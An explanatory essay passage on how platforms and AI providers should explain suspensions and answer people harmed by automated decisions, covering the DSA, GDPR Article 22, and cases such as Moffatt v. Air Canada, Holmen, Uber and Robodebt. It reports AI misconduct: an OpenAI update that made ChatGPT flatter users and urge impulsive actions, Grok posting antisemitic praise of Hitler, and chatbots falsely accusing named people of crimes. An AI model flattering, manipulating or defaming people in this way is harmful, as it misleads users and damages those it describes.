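Forty extra runs are few enough for a suspension but may be too many for every deleted comment. An employer can use the same method on a CV, for instance by removing a career gap or changing the applicant's name. If changing the name changes the ranking, the employer has found an influence that the model's written reasons might well have left out.

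### A poor suspension notice and a better one

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts in September 2026. The one-line explanation for the Facebook ban was that her account "doesn't follow our rules", according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News. *Instagram thinks I'm doing meth* (Elvin, 2026) describes a slightly more detailed explanation. Views of Jo Elvin's Stories fell from at least 10,000 to about 800, and Meta's AI assistant later told her that one from 30 July had "promoted drug use". She had to file an appeal before she could see which Story it was.

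A notice of the kind Ault received would tell the knife maker almost nothing:

> Your account doesn't follow our rules on safety. We have suspended it. You can request a review.

The platform could instead write:

> On 5 March we removed a post from your account and suspended the account in all countries until 19 March. You published the post on 4 March at 18:12. It read: "Finished the Widowmaker today. Hand-forged, 20 cm, €90, message me." Rule 7.2 bans the sale of weapons but allows kitchen knives. An automated system found your post and labelled it a weapon sale. It received the text but not your photo. Nobody had reported the post, and no member of staff has looked at it. We ran the post through the system 20 more times with the words "chef's knife" added, and it allowed the post 19 times. If you were selling a kitchen knife, you can tell us and a member of staff will review your case.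 This was your second violation in a year, after a warning on 12 January. A second violation leads to a 14-day suspension. You can complain free of charge until 5 September using the link below, which works while your account is suspended. You can also go to a certified dispute settlement body or to court.

The notice gives the label, what the system received and how the result changed in a test. It doesn't describe what the model "thought". The length of the suspension comes from a fixed rule about repeat violations, so the platform can explain that part exactly.

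### Article 17 of the Digital Services Act

EU law already requires something like the better notice. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content, payments, service or accounts. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this statement the most developed existing example of a record with prescribed content for each decision. The table follows the items in the text published by the Council of the EU.

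| What Article 17 requires | Poor notice | Better notice |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | A suspension of unknown length | Removal of the post, and suspension in all countries until 19 March |
| The facts relied on and, where relevant, whether someone reported the content | Nothing | The post, its date, the earlier warning, and that nobody had reported it |
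| Any use of automation in finding the content or deciding | Nothing | Automation did both |
| If the content is allegedly illegal, the law and why the content breaks it | Not applicable | Not applicable, because the platform relies on its own rules |
| If it breaks the platform's terms, the rule and why the content breaks it | "Our rules on safety" | Rule 7.2, the label and the result of the rerun |
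| How to seek redress | "You can request a review" | An internal complaint, a dispute settlement body or a court |

Explaining why the content breaks the rule is the hardest item for a platform that uses a language model. Article 17 doesn't require the platform to rerun the model, but without a rerun it may have little to offer except the model's own explanation. The statement must also be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and it must let the person use her means of redress effectively. A link to a complaint form would not be enough if she doesn't know which post to defend.

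If the platform has the person's electronic contact details, it must provide the statement no later than the day the restriction starts. Demoting content counts as a restriction, so a user in the EU should not have to infer it from falling view counts, as Elvin did. The act exempts small platforms from many of its duties, including handling internal complaints, but they must still provide this statement.

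Article 17 applies only when the platform objects to information the user provided, though. The No Kings account set off the security system by reading other people's pages, so the article, taken literally, doesn't cover a suspension like that. A chatbot's refusal to answer a question probably falls outside it too, as does an employer's rejection of a job applicant. People affected by these decisions have to rely on the other laws, such as the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act.

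### How specific the statements are

Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Most studies of it are critical. According to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026), nearly half the platforms analysed in *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) gave no meaningful information beyond a mandatory category label. Other research cited there found that platforms seldom fill in the optional fields and that their free-text explanations are often formulaic. One study annotated 100 of TikTok's statements, matched them to its terms of service, and found that both often used broad, catch-all phrases.

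The better notice to the knife maker is quite specific, even though it relies on the platform's own terms and not on a law. Relying on such terms is therefore not in itself a sign of catch-all reporting, although Ranucci and colleagues also treat it as one, citing an estimate that over 99.8% of statements do so.

They also argue, more originally, that the database's form may itself encourage vagueness. It offers 17 categories, one of which is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The official subheadings for that category include nudity and age restrictions, although "protection of minors" also covers age restrictions. A platform can often accurately choose either a specific category or the catch-all. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 sort the terms of 31 services into the categories, and 21.4% of its labels were the catch-all. This evidence is weaker, because a human reader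 who checked a sample agreed with only about 30% of the model's labels.

The database cannot show how good the notices themselves are. It omits the removed content and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, redress options, so a vague entry could correspond to a much clearer notice. User complaints suggest that many notices are vague too. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, received more than 750 eligible public comments on its first case about an account ban. The Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) says they came largely from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or believed the reason was wrong. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments don't measure how common the problem is.

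The board wants platforms to name the rule, the penalty and the options for appeal, and to disclose any role that automation or a government request played. It also says people must still be able to read the reasons after they lose their account. A platform can easily overlook this if it delivers its notices inside the app.

### Withholding reasons to prevent evasion

Platforms also have a reason to say less. A spammer with a thousand accounts can learn from each notice, change one thing and try again. The notice to the knife maker would show a dealer in fighting knives that the words "chef's knife" get a post through. He could have guessed this from the published rule, but the notice would confirm it.

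Article 17 makes one exception that addresses this worry. Platforms owe no statement for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or roughly, spam. The exception makes sense, but if a platform mistakes an honest seller like the knife maker for a spammer, it may send her nothing, and she will have trouble discovering the mistake. For everyone else, the platform can argue about how much detail is "reasonably possible", a standard that has no benchmark, as Ranucci and colleagues point out.

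People who are wrongly suspended have a lot to lose when they get no explanation. Constantin reports that hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and that she then lost the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Meta could not have shown her such material, but a notice giving the time of the upload and the device used could have pointed to the hackers. An actual offender would have learned little from it.

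How much an explanation helps an abuser depends on what it reveals. Someone who posted a threat already knows what it said, so a platform reveals very little by quoting it and naming the rule it broke. The platform reveals more if it discloses how it links accounts or how many requests per minute trigger an alarm. Platforms therefore have a fairly strong case for keeping detection methods secret, but a weak one for withholding the rule or the content.

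An explanation may also need to leave out who complained. In the Oversight Board's case, a man had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta acted on the threats only after she complained to employees she knew. Naming her as the source could have put her in more danger. Article 17 requires platforms to identify the person who reported the content only where strictly necessary. The board agreed with the ban, but thought quicker enforcement might have given the man more chances to understand what he was doing wrong and stop.

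A platform can protect its methods without sending everyone a vague notice:

- It can describe the behaviour and keep the threshold secret. Meta did this in the No Kings case.
- It can give the rule and the content to everyone, and the results of reruns only to people who have verified their identity. That is a small burden for the knife maker and a large one for someone with a thousand accounts.
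- It can give an independent reviewer the full file, including the detection signals, under a duty of confidentiality. The EU's Court of Justice prescribed something similar for trade secrets in credit scoring.
- It can tell the account holder that it has withheld something and why, and keep a record of who approved this.

The independent reviewer is the best option when secret evidence decided the case, but only the account holder knows where she was on the night of the upload or who else had her password. The reviewer should therefore be able to ask her questions that the evidence raises, such as whether she logged in from another country on a certain day, even if she can't see the evidence.

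Platforms could also measure how much detailed reasons help abusers. A platform that now sends vague notices could send detailed ones to a random half of the people it suspends, then compare how often each group breaks the same rule again and how often each wins an appeal. If the detailed notices led to more successful appeals and very few extra repeat violations, the platform would have little reason to keep sending vague ones.

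## Answering people harmed by what an AI system said

The knife maker can ask the platform to restore her account, but someone who acted on a chatbot's false advice, or whom a chatbot falsely accused of a crime, has no decision to reverse. Nobody measured them against a rule, so a notice would have no principal reasons to list. A counterfactual explanation wouldn't help either, because nothing about them needed to be different.

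A user who relied on false information needs the right information quickly, ideally while they can still cancel a booking or stop taking a medicine. They also need to know whether the company will cover their loss. Both matter much more to them than why the system got it wrong.

A user who received dangerous or abusive content may not recognise it as a fault. If a chatbot has encouraged someone to stop their medication, the company has to find that user without waiting for a complaint, tell them the advice was wrong and offer them a person to talk to. A user whom the system insulted or threatened will want an apology and some assurance that it won't happen again.

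A person whom an AI system describes or depicts to others may have no account with the company and no way to see the output. They need the exact words or picture, the number of people who received it, and a way to stop it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a class action from January 2026 by a woman who alleges that xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images from photos she had posted on X. Someone in her position also needs copies as evidence.

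### What to say within hours and what to say later

An adequate answer has seven parts:

| Part | What the person receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Confirmation that the company has the complaint, and an apology if the output was plainly wrong | Within hours |
| Record of the output | The exact text or image, with its date and time; for a third person, also how many people received it | The text within hours, the number after a search of the logs |
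| Correction | The right information, or confirmation that a claim about the person has no basis | Within hours if the facts are easy to check |
| Cause | What the company has established, what it thinks likely, and what it doesn't know | After an investigation |
| What the company changed | Each change and its date | A temporary block within hours, a lasting fix after tests |
| Remedy | A refund, compensation, or a correction sent to everyone who received the false statement | Small, clear losses at once, others after an investigation |
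| Human contact | A named person with authority to act | In the first message |

The company should save the output before it changes anything. It should then correct the error without waiting to find the cause, because the person needs the correction whatever the cause was.

Suppose a chatbot has falsely told someone that a man has a conviction for fraud. The company could send him this on the same day:

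> We received your complaint at 09:40 today, and we are sorry. Our logs show that at 21:14 yesterday our chatbot answered a question about you by stating that you have a conviction for fraud. The full passage is below. It cited no source, and we have found none. At 11:15 we stopped the chatbot from answering questions about criminal convictions under your name. We do not yet know why it produced the statement or how many other people received it. We will write again by 19 March, even if we still have no complete answer. Marta Lind, whose number is below, is handling your case and can approve compensation.

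If another user asked the question, the company can give the man the passage about him without identifying that user. Blocking the man's name is a stopgap, since it also affects everyone who shares it.

The company should use its logs and rerun the case to find the cause, since a chatbot's explanation of its own output is unreliable. It must also test the fix, because a model can repeat a false claim in other words. If none of 300 varied questions makes the model repeat the claim, it probably does so for fewer than 1% of such questions. That would reassure someone whom almost nobody looks up, but it could still mean thousands of repeats for a celebrity.

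### A bereavement fare on Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the chatbot's answer, which told customers to apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare six days after the chat.

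After months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon instead of a refund, and Moffatt did not accept it.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of it against another. In February 2024, a year after the employee's admission, he ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which covered the excess fare of C$650.88 plus interest and fees.

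Rivers never learned why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, because Air Canada told him nothing about how it worked. He could still award damages, since the airline had not taken reasonable care and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. A company can therefore pay a claim like this before explaining the fault. But the claim might well have failed without the screenshot, and few customers think to take one, so the company should keep the conversation and give the customer a copy on request.

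Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues from the case that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it treats human staff. This seems right for the customer, who dealt only with the airline. If the software's provider was at fault, the airline can take that up with the provider.

### Two companies explain a faulty update

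On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company could see the problem by Sunday and changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published a short post within days, then a much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may together have weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. One of these changes rewarded answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI also admitted that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, and that it had launched anyway because users in a small trial liked the new version.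 It promised to treat such behaviour in a model as a reason to block future launches.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a technical outage. The comparison is apt, but a postmortem is written for people who want to know how a system failed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some may have quit a job or broken with a relative because the faulty version encouraged them to. The second post gave them no contact and no remedy. OpenAI knew the dates and the version, so it could have placed a short warning in every conversation from those days.

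xAI's turn came in July 2025. Late on 7 July it updated the software that feeds Grok its instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI apologised that Friday and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes at length. Its engineers had run experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI removed the outdated code and published the new instructions.

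This explanation is more specific than OpenAI's, but xAI seems to have been too sure of it. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that xAI's statement called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". The next day xAI's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the instructions, but that "too much garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025). The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If removing a line from the instructions stops the abuse, the line contributed to it, but the model may have contributed too, since a different model might have followed the same line without praising Hitler. xAI could have written that the instructions triggered the posts and that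 it was still examining the model.

xAI apologised to everyone at once. Its statement, as Engadget quotes it, contained nothing for the individuals whom Grok had abused.

### False statements about a named person

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. The privacy group noyb (2025), which took up his case, pointed out that the answer combined this false story with his real home town and the real number of his sons. Holmen fears that a reader would believe it, because "some think that there is no smoke without fire" (BBC, *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

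When Holmen complained, OpenAI sent what noyb calls a "template-answer". The company later told the press that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. noyb accepts that a repeat is now less likely, because ChatGPT can search the web. But Holmen can't learn from a general statement about updates whether anyone else received the story, or whether OpenAI has tested the new models on his name.

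noyb asked the Norwegian regulator in March 2025 to order OpenAI to delete the output and *fine-tune* the model, meaning train it further so that it stops producing false results about him. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since taken the lead, and noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing. An earlier complaint has moved just as slowly. It concerned a wrong birth date for noyb's founder, Max Schrems, which OpenAI told him it could not stop ChatGPT from generating, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). The case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the group filed in Austria in April 2024, that an Irish complaints unit received the file only in January 2025, and that the case was still open 19 months after filing. The Irish regulator is also busier than before. Contacts rose by 45% in 2025, largely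 because people now use language models to draft complaints, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports.

Two German publishing companies went to court and got a result in under four months. In January 2026, Google's AI-generated overview answered a search for one company's name and "scam" with "Yes", and described subscription traps and dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The overview had confused the publishers with unrelated firms, and the main source it cited didn't mention the publishers.

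LG München I (2026), a judgment from a regional court in Munich, records how Google handled the complaint. The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. That was a good correction, but nobody had told the publishers what had gone wrong.

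Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it drew connections that none of the linked pages made. The judges also saw a gap in protection if Google had to act only on obvious violations, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims. Google could have compared the overview with its sources but had not done so, even after the complaint. The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google announced that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

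American plaintiffs have had more trouble. ChatGPT generated a false allegation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters when a journalist used it to research a lawsuit. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds. The court found, among other things, that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

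A company that has received a complaint will find that argument harder to make. In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a suit by the activist Robert Starbuck. He alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of serious crimes after he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 and wrote to its legal department twice in 2025. He says one employee tried to help him, then wrote that she had failed and had resigned. The judge decided only that these allegations could support a claim, not whether they are true.

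Starbuck also relies on an "admission" by Google's AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge allowed this for now as a possibility. It is very weak evidence, because a chatbot can invent a user count as easily as it can invent a conviction. But Starbuck has little other evidence until Google opens its logs, so a company should search its logs and tell the person the statements were about how many users received them.

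That figure also shows how widely a correction has to be sent, because changing the model doesn't inform people who have already read the false statement. In another suit that Quinn Emanuel describes, the solar company LTL LED alleges that customers cancelled contracts because of a statement that Google's tool had fabricated, and it seeks more than $100 million. If the logs show who received such a statement, the company that runs the AI system can send those users a correction without giving their names to anyone.

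### What the law adds

Article 86 of the AI Act covers only decisions, so it gives people harmed by what an AI system said no right to an explanation. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell them anything either, but it does require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The provider must normally report within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died, but may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. This is also a sensible way to answer the person harmed.

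It also does not cover most of the cases above, because a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents, but again to authorities. The Munich judges found that, under the act, the publishers could only complain to the market surveillance authority.

The GDPR gives individuals the right to have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16 and, on certain grounds, erased under Article 17. The publishers could not use these rights, since the regulation protects only natural persons. Holmen can, but the rights fit a credit bureau much better than a language model, because a model has no entry to change as a bureau does.

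The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes another complaint against OpenAI, from someone in the Netherlands who had asked for all their personal data in the training set. OpenAI answered that it does not index that data by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and found no match for the complainant's, but such a search would not catch every passage about someone. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The commission closed the case when the complainant did not reply, almost two years after the original request.

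This kind of filtering would not help Holmen much, because the murder story was probably never in the training data. Removing true facts about him could even lead the model to invent more. Correcting the error in his case has to mean controlling the model's output, by a block, by fine-tuning or by making the model check a source first. A regulator could order OpenAI to test for the false claim and report how often it recurs, without settling what it means to correct data inside a model.

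The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives people harmed by an AI system a way to get evidence from the company they are suing. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Under Article 9, a person who sues for compensation and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. With disclosure, the claimant can use internal tests and logs that the company might not have volunteered to try to work out what caused the harm.

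The directive helps only some of the people in this section, because it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It would not cover Moffatt's excess fare, which would be pure economic loss, or Holmen's damaged reputation, unless the story made him ill. A user whom a chatbot encouraged to harm himself has a much better case, but the provider may still dispute it, because the directive's recitals exclude "information" from the definition of a product. The provider could argue that bad advice is information, and the user could answer that the defect lies in the software that produces such advice, but courts have not yet decided the question.

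### When staff read a conversation

A lawsuit comes too late for a user who is in danger now, so some providers run classifiers over conversations and send certain ones to human staff. OpenAI described its practice in *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025. If its systems detected a user planning to harm others, a small trained team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account. If the team saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company might contact the police. Citing privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police at that time, and ChatGPT directed those users to crisis lines instead. The next month, OpenAI added alerts for parents who had linked their account to a teenager's, sent after trained staff had reviewed signs of acute distress.

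Users can learn this from such posts and from privacy policies, which few people read before sending a desperate message. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to publish their protocol for conversations about suicide and to refer users at risk to crisis services, but it does not require a human to read the conversations.

The privacy objection is serious. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and if they learn that staff may read their conversations, those in most distress may stop talking. False alarms make the intrusion worse. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations contain a real threat, and a classifier flags 90 of them along with one in every thousand harmless conversations. Staff would then read about 10,000 harmless conversations to find the 90 real threats. The harmless ones would include conversations with crime writers,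 people venting about an ex-partner, and patients describing intrusive thoughts.

Defenders of review can use the same numbers to argue that, with fewer than one flag in a hundred genuine, alerting the police automatically would be far more dangerous than having a trained person look first. Review can also be less intrusive than it sounds if staff see only the flagged passage and its context, without the user's name until they decide to act, and if the company logs every access.

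This reply is convincing for threats against others, where a victim has no other protection. It is weaker for users who may harm only themselves. The chatbot can offer to bring in a human if these users accept, which removes most of the privacy problem, though some people in danger will decline. In both cases the company should explain the practice in the chat window before the user confides anything. It should also tell users afterwards that someone has read their conversation, unless telling them would put a person at risk.

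## Deciding which decisions must wait for a human

OpenAI said in 2025 that trained staff read a flagged conversation before the company contacts the police. Few organisations could have a person review every refusal or suspension before it takes effect. A deployer therefore has to choose which decisions need prior review and which can take effect at once, with appeal review for anyone who objects. For some decisions, the law already specifies which is required.

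### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

Article 22 restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The EU's data protection authorities read it in their 2017 guidelines as a prohibition, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it, as Rijo explains. A deployer can check a planned system by asking five questions:

1. **Is there a decision?** A score that determines what happens to someone can count, even if another company acts on it.
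2. **Is it solely automated?** The guidelines require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". An employee who approves every score without considering the case doesn't take the decision outside Article 22.
3. **Is the effect legal or similarly significant?** A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when an authority refuses a social benefit. For similarly significant effects, recital 71 gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention.
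4. **Does an exception apply?** The system may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents.
5. **Does the deployer offer the required safeguards?** Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

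Under Article 22, if a decision is significant and no exception applies, a human must decide before it takes effect. If the contract or consent exception applies, the system can decide alone, and the deployer must provide human intervention only to people who ask for it. Article 22 therefore requires prior review less often than its wording suggests.

The refused loan applicant's case clearly passes the first three questions. The lender would probably rely on the contract exception, but regulators read "necessary" strictly. A lender with 20 applications a week would struggle to show that it needs to automate refusals, while one with 20,000 a day has a better argument. Consent is a weak alternative, because the applicant cannot choose freely if the lender offers no other way to apply.

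A right to human intervention on request also protects only people who know about it. Nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of this right, according to research by the Dutch data protection authority reported by the trade publication PPC Land.

### The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores

Deployers and providers could once easily avoid Article 22. The company that calculated a score could say it decided nothing, and the company that used the score could say its own staff had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely closed this loophole on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau.

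A lender refused a woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA for information about her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but wouldn't disclose how much weight it gave each factor. It argued that lenders made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender had made a decision, it would have to explain a score it didn't understand, while the bureau that understood the score would have no duty to explain it.

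The ruling makes it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal human reviewer. But the Court didn't say how much reliance on the score is too much, and the override rate isn't enough to tell. If loan officers follow the score in 98% of cases, they may be deferring to it, or it may usually be right. As in Colorado, the deployer needs a record of what else its staff considered. The issue also arises well outside banking. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

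### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained through a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

The decision covers 2018 to 2022, when Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were flagged for possible fraud or whose ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated the accounts of those whose ratings stayed low. Signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

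The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers with a blocked account could not earn anything through Uber, so the effect was significant. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers less about the automated decisions than Article 13 requires. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. Uber has since stopped the violations.

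Uber disputes much of this, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that none became permanent without human review, and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

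That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation. It leaves out everyone the software suspended temporarily on suspicion of fraud, possibly a much larger group. The number may help Uber argue for a smaller fine, but it weakens any claim that human review was impractical, because 126 cases a year is about ten reviews a month.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The fine is about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover, and the maximum is 4%. According to PPC Land, companies have overturned or are challenging close to 40% of the total value of GDPR fines. The appeal could matter to other deployers if the judges decide whether a brief suspension is significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

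### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22. The proposed text replaces people's right "not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It also states that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

The first change is less radical than it sounds, because an organisation needs one of the same three grounds under both versions. The second would matter more, because the lender with 20 applications a week could automate its refusals without explaining why an employee couldn't handle them. Uber could have argued that deactivating fraudulent drivers was necessary for its contracts with them, although it would still have had to give them information and, on request, human intervention.

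EU governments, which negotiate in the Council, have moved back towards the current text. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), noting that the Council seemed to have dropped the change to the article's structure. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a submission in Germany's lobbying register, objects to the second draft as practically the same as the existing article. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the right "not to be subject" to such decisions.

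But the May draft appears to keep part of the Commission's idea in a recital, under which an organisation may automate a contractual decision even if a human could also make it. A lender could cite this recital against the strict reading of "necessary" even if the article hardly changed.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The position probably keeps the Article 22 right, since the earlier drafts all moved towards keeping it. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22, so a deployer affected by the wording should check the agreed text.

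Talks can start only once the European Parliament has its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Until a new law takes effect, deployers must follow the current Article 22.

### Britain, platform work and medical denials

The United Kingdom relaxed its version on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a significant decision automatically, though strict conditions remain if it uses sensitive data. It must tell the person about the decision and let her respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

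A British lender can therefore refuse the loan applicant automatically, as long as a human reviews her case if she objects. Colorado's right to human review also applies after the decision. Later review may work for a loan, but when someone relies on a payment for rent, a human needs to review the case before the payment is stopped.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, takes the opposite approach. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a platform, with no exception for contracts or consent. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. On its wording, even the brief suspensions that Uber describes would now need a human decision. The rule is simple and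 hard to evade, but a platform will need staff on duty even at 3 a.m. to suspend a driver's stolen account.

Several American rules apply only to denials of medical care. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision. Texas and Arizona have passed similar laws. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private health plans for older and disabled Americans, require a professional with relevant expertise to review a medical denial before the plan issues it.

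Insurers can still approve care automatically under these rules. This seems sensible, because a wrong denial can harm a patient's health, which is worse than an insurer losing money on a wrong approval. It also leaves clinicians fewer cases to review. Other deployers could likewise require human review only for adverse decisions.

Having a clinician sign the denial is not enough, though. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but it doesn't generally require them to make the individual decisions.

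### Robodebt

The Australian welfare algorithm that Vredenburgh cites was part of Robodebt, a scheme that shows what can happen when an agency removes a human check. Before the scheme, officials compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. If the two didn't match, an official looked into the case and could ask an employer for payslips before claiming any money back.

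From 2015 the government automated most of this work. The software calculated a debt from a person's average income over the year, unless they proved what they had actually earned. Some people had to find payslips from several years earlier.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income was A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. The software would calculate that she had A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight she claimed benefits.

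An official with her payslips would have seen the mistake at once, but one told to apply the average would have made the same mistake as the software. The old check worked because officials had to look for better evidence. It also limited how many people the agency could pursue, and after automation the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

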